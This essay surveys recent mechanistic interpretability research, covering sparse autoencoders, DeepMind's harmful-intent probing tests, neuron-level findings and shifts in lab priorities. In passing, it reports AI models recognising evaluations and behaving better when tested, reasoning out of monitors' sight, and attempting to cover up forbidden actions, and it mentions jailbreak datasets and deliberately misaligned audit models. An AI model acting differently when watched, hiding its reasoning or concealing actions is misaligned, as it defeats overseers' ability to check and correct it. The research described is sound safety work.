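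The formula used to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) measures reconstruction error and sparsity, but not whether the features are meaningful. Researchers hoped that if a few features were enough to rebuild each activation, those features would be the concepts the model uses. In 2024, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, described a design with a better trade-off between error and sparsity than the usual ones. Such comparisons are quick and unambiguous, but hard to interpret. Suppose two SAEs both use 50 features per token, and one leaves 15 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained while the other leaves 20. The first has the better score, but the missing 15 per cent could still include whatever a safety researcher was looking for.

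Readability scores can mislead too. A common method is to have a language model describe the texts that activate a feature, test how well the description predicts the feature's activations, and average the results over all features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, point out that an SAE could score well this way even if most of its features contribute little. For a model with 4,000 activations, an SAE could have 96,000 features that each respond to one particular pair of words and 4,000 that simply copy the activations. Then 96 per cent of the features would be easy to describe, but the other 4 per cent would do nearly all the reconstruction. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

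### Google DeepMind's practical tests

In March 2025 the same team published a test of SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task that people outside interpretability would care about. The team compared SAEs with a linear probe trained on labelled examples. It expected the probe to do at least as well on familiar kinds of prompt, but expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up coincidences in the training data.

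The model was Gemma 2 9B, and the training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wording meant to get past a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful because they quoted a dangerous request, but they asked only how many words it contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

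The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC (where 1 is a perfect score) of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

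The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction â instead of the original activations. The table gives the resulting drop in performance.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE with further training on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction seemed to lose almost nothing on familiar prompts, but the loss was more than 15 times as large on unfamiliar ones, where a safety tool would matter most.

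SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones detected question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without SAEs could expose similar flaws. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted SAEs to do better, describe being "initially tricked by promising results" several times, until they tried hard to find a strong baseline and the advantage disappeared.

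Smith and colleagues decided to put less work into SAEs because of their own result and other groups' findings that SAEs did poorly at steering models and at removing knowledge from them. They did not think their own result alone justified the change. They said they weren't giving up on SAEs, but speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They were also unsure why the SAEs had failed. The SAEs may have missed the right concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might have lost.

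The choice of task also limits the conclusion. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it has an advantage at finding things people already know how to label. Researchers wanted SAEs partly to find things nobody had thought to look for, and DeepMind's team still considers them good at that. Evidence from AuditBench is mixed, since SAEs helped its AI investigator little overall but a great deal with one model.

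Later work raised doubts about whether SAEs find real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, and SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a well-known experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested so many small regions that some matched by chance. Similarly, SAEs, probes and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

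### The case against reverse engineering

Two months after DeepMind's announcement, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability's problems went well beyond SAEs. They think neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following individual molecules. If a paragraph could explain the behaviour of a current model, whose weights take up terabytes, they argue that engineers could probably have built something far simpler. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

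Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent" and want it to receive fewer resources. They support this with a list of disappointments. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop, which studies patterns across many neurons and adjusts those patterns directly.

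Their list is weaker evidence against mechanistic interpretability than it looks, because it includes saliency maps, which are not mechanistic interpretability in Olah's sense. The compression argument is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model in terms people can hold in their heads. It is weaker against explanations of a single behaviour, such as the IOI circuit, which don't have to summarise everything the model has learned. ARC avoids the argument altogether by allowing explanations as large as the network.

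### The pragmatic turn and the ambitious reply

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the team's move away from full reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help powerful AI go well, and chooses a *proxy task* that it can test on today's models. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail. Researchers can still do open-ended exploration for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, but then they have to find a task that would confirm the insight or move on.

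The DeepMind team's main example is an audit by Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such a change reveals hidden behaviour or causes new behaviour. The concern is reasonable, because a similar change produced false confessions in AuditBench.

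Proxy tasks can go wrong in the same way as reconstruction scores. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss a more careful liar. The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would make researchers believe they were closer to the real goal. Improvements in SAE reconstruction failed this test because nobody knew how small the error had to be before the tool became useful.

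Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in April 2025 for developing the equivalent of an MRI scanner that would fully reveal a model's inner workings before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track. Such a complete account is attractive for safety because it would cover failures that researchers haven't imagined, as well as those they can already study with proxy tasks. DeepMind's team calls ambitious work "one bet among several" and thinks researchers should judge it by its practical results as well, though it doesn't claim that a complete account is impossible.

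Barez and colleagues organised their November 2026 survey around whether understanding models makes them safer. They think present behavioural methods can miss a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, so researchers need tools that look inside. But they write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for such failures. The risks of interpretability they list include false confidence from partial understanding and taking resources from other safety work.

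### Single neurons reconsidered

The strongest recent support for ambitious interpretability is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026), which challenges the reason for using SAEs by arguing that most neurons were understandable all along. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and its negative activations. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main function, 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

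Cammarata thinks he and others misread the original evidence. The circuit that introduced superposition in *Zoom In* seemed to show a car feature spreading into unrelated dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. He now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no published second example. He attributes much of the remaining confusion to how neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

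He calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. His colleagues made firmer measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents describe neurons. Given a description, another model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text.

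Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron that responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

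Neurons were readable, but they didn't outperform existing tools at every practical job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAEs had in DeepMind's tests. Without extra training or labels, though, neurons beat keyword searches, steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

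Within weeks, a pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), published an objection, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The sparsity measurements by Tigges and colleagues came from a single model, so inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a person trying to follow a large model's reasoning would have many more of them to read.

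### Anthropic's change of priorities

Ten days after Shone and Dunlap's posts, Anthropic announced that full understanding was no longer its interpretability team's main focus. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so monitoring only its written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is the need to find out why AI systems have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

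Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into ordinary text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One such tool also shows how practice has changed since the early work on SAEs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training score is again reconstruction, which doesn't directly reward true descriptions. But this time the researchers included tests on practical work in the paper that introduced the method. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the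 model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers checked these findings with independent methods. AI agents that used the tool also beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

By the end of 2026, two of the leading company teams, at DeepMind and Anthropic, had moved away from complete reverse engineering just as Cammarata and others were giving new reasons to attempt it. The teams changed direction because they doubted that the ambitious work would produce useful results soon enough. MIRI gave a similar reason for closing its agent foundations team, but its researchers had to look for new funding, while those at DeepMind and Anthropic could apply their skills to other safety work in the same companies.

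### Growth, error and correction

Fast feedback helped interpretability grow even when researchers were measuring the wrong thing. A student who reduced reconstruction error had a clear result and a publishable paper, whether or not anyone could use the SAE. The number of mechanistic interpretability papers that Khanbayov and Kurban counted almost quadrupled in 2025, even though DeepMind announced its negative results that year. Conference papers take months to write and review, so the 2026 figures will better show whether those results discouraged researchers.

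A wrong turn in a field this size wastes a lot of researchers' time. Arb Research estimated in 2025 that sparse coding had 50 to 100 full-time equivalents, so 18 months of work comes to 75 to 150 researcher-years. Tiling agents, natural abstractions, the learning-theoretic agenda and heuristic explanations had at most 33 between them, so the same effort would have kept all four going for two to four and a half years. This overstates the waste, because fewer people were probably working on SAEs in 2024, and the work led to some real discoveries and trained people who went on to do other things.

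The field's size also helped researchers find the mistake. DeepMind's team changed its mind only because several groups had independently tested SAEs on different tasks, which a field of five people could hardly have done. Nanda's MATS stream, which had helped the field expand, produced the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Seven of the eight people who wrote DeepMind's paper on a better SAE design also signed its report on how badly SAEs had done. They were able to do this because they had other interpretability work to move to, whereas someone whose whole agenda depends on one definition has more to lose by finding a flaw in it.

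But the correction came mostly from changing the test. The comparison with linear probes needed one model, a few thousand prompts and a small team, and DeepMind's researchers now say they would have made much faster progress in 2024 if they had used practical tasks from the start. The field's size also did little to protect it from a mistaken premise. If Cammarata is right about superposition, researchers built a large body of work on a misreading of one circuit and took six years to go back and check it. Each new tool that assumed superposition gave more people a reason to carry on without checking. Rapid growth therefore seems to help a field correct its errors when a small experiment can compare a method with a clear alternative, but much less when everyone shares the mistaken assumption.

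A conceptual programme should decide how to check that a score is relevant before recruiting people to improve it. Someone who wants to apply logical induction could build a method for judging unproved mathematical claims, decide what result would count as failure, and then compare the method's confidence with that of an ordinary language model. Failure would be evidence against the claim that the theory helps to build better systems. ARC's contest used random sampling as a simple baseline, and its strong performance in the first phase gave ARC information that an easier comparison would have hidden.

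A programme can also pay somebody to attack its founding assumptions, which is easier while few people depend on them. And it needs a plan for cases where no good practical test exists. DeepMind's team usually recommends waiting until more capable models make better tests possible. Waiting is sensible for most research but risky for ELK, because the failure ARC worries about would go unnoticed when it happened.
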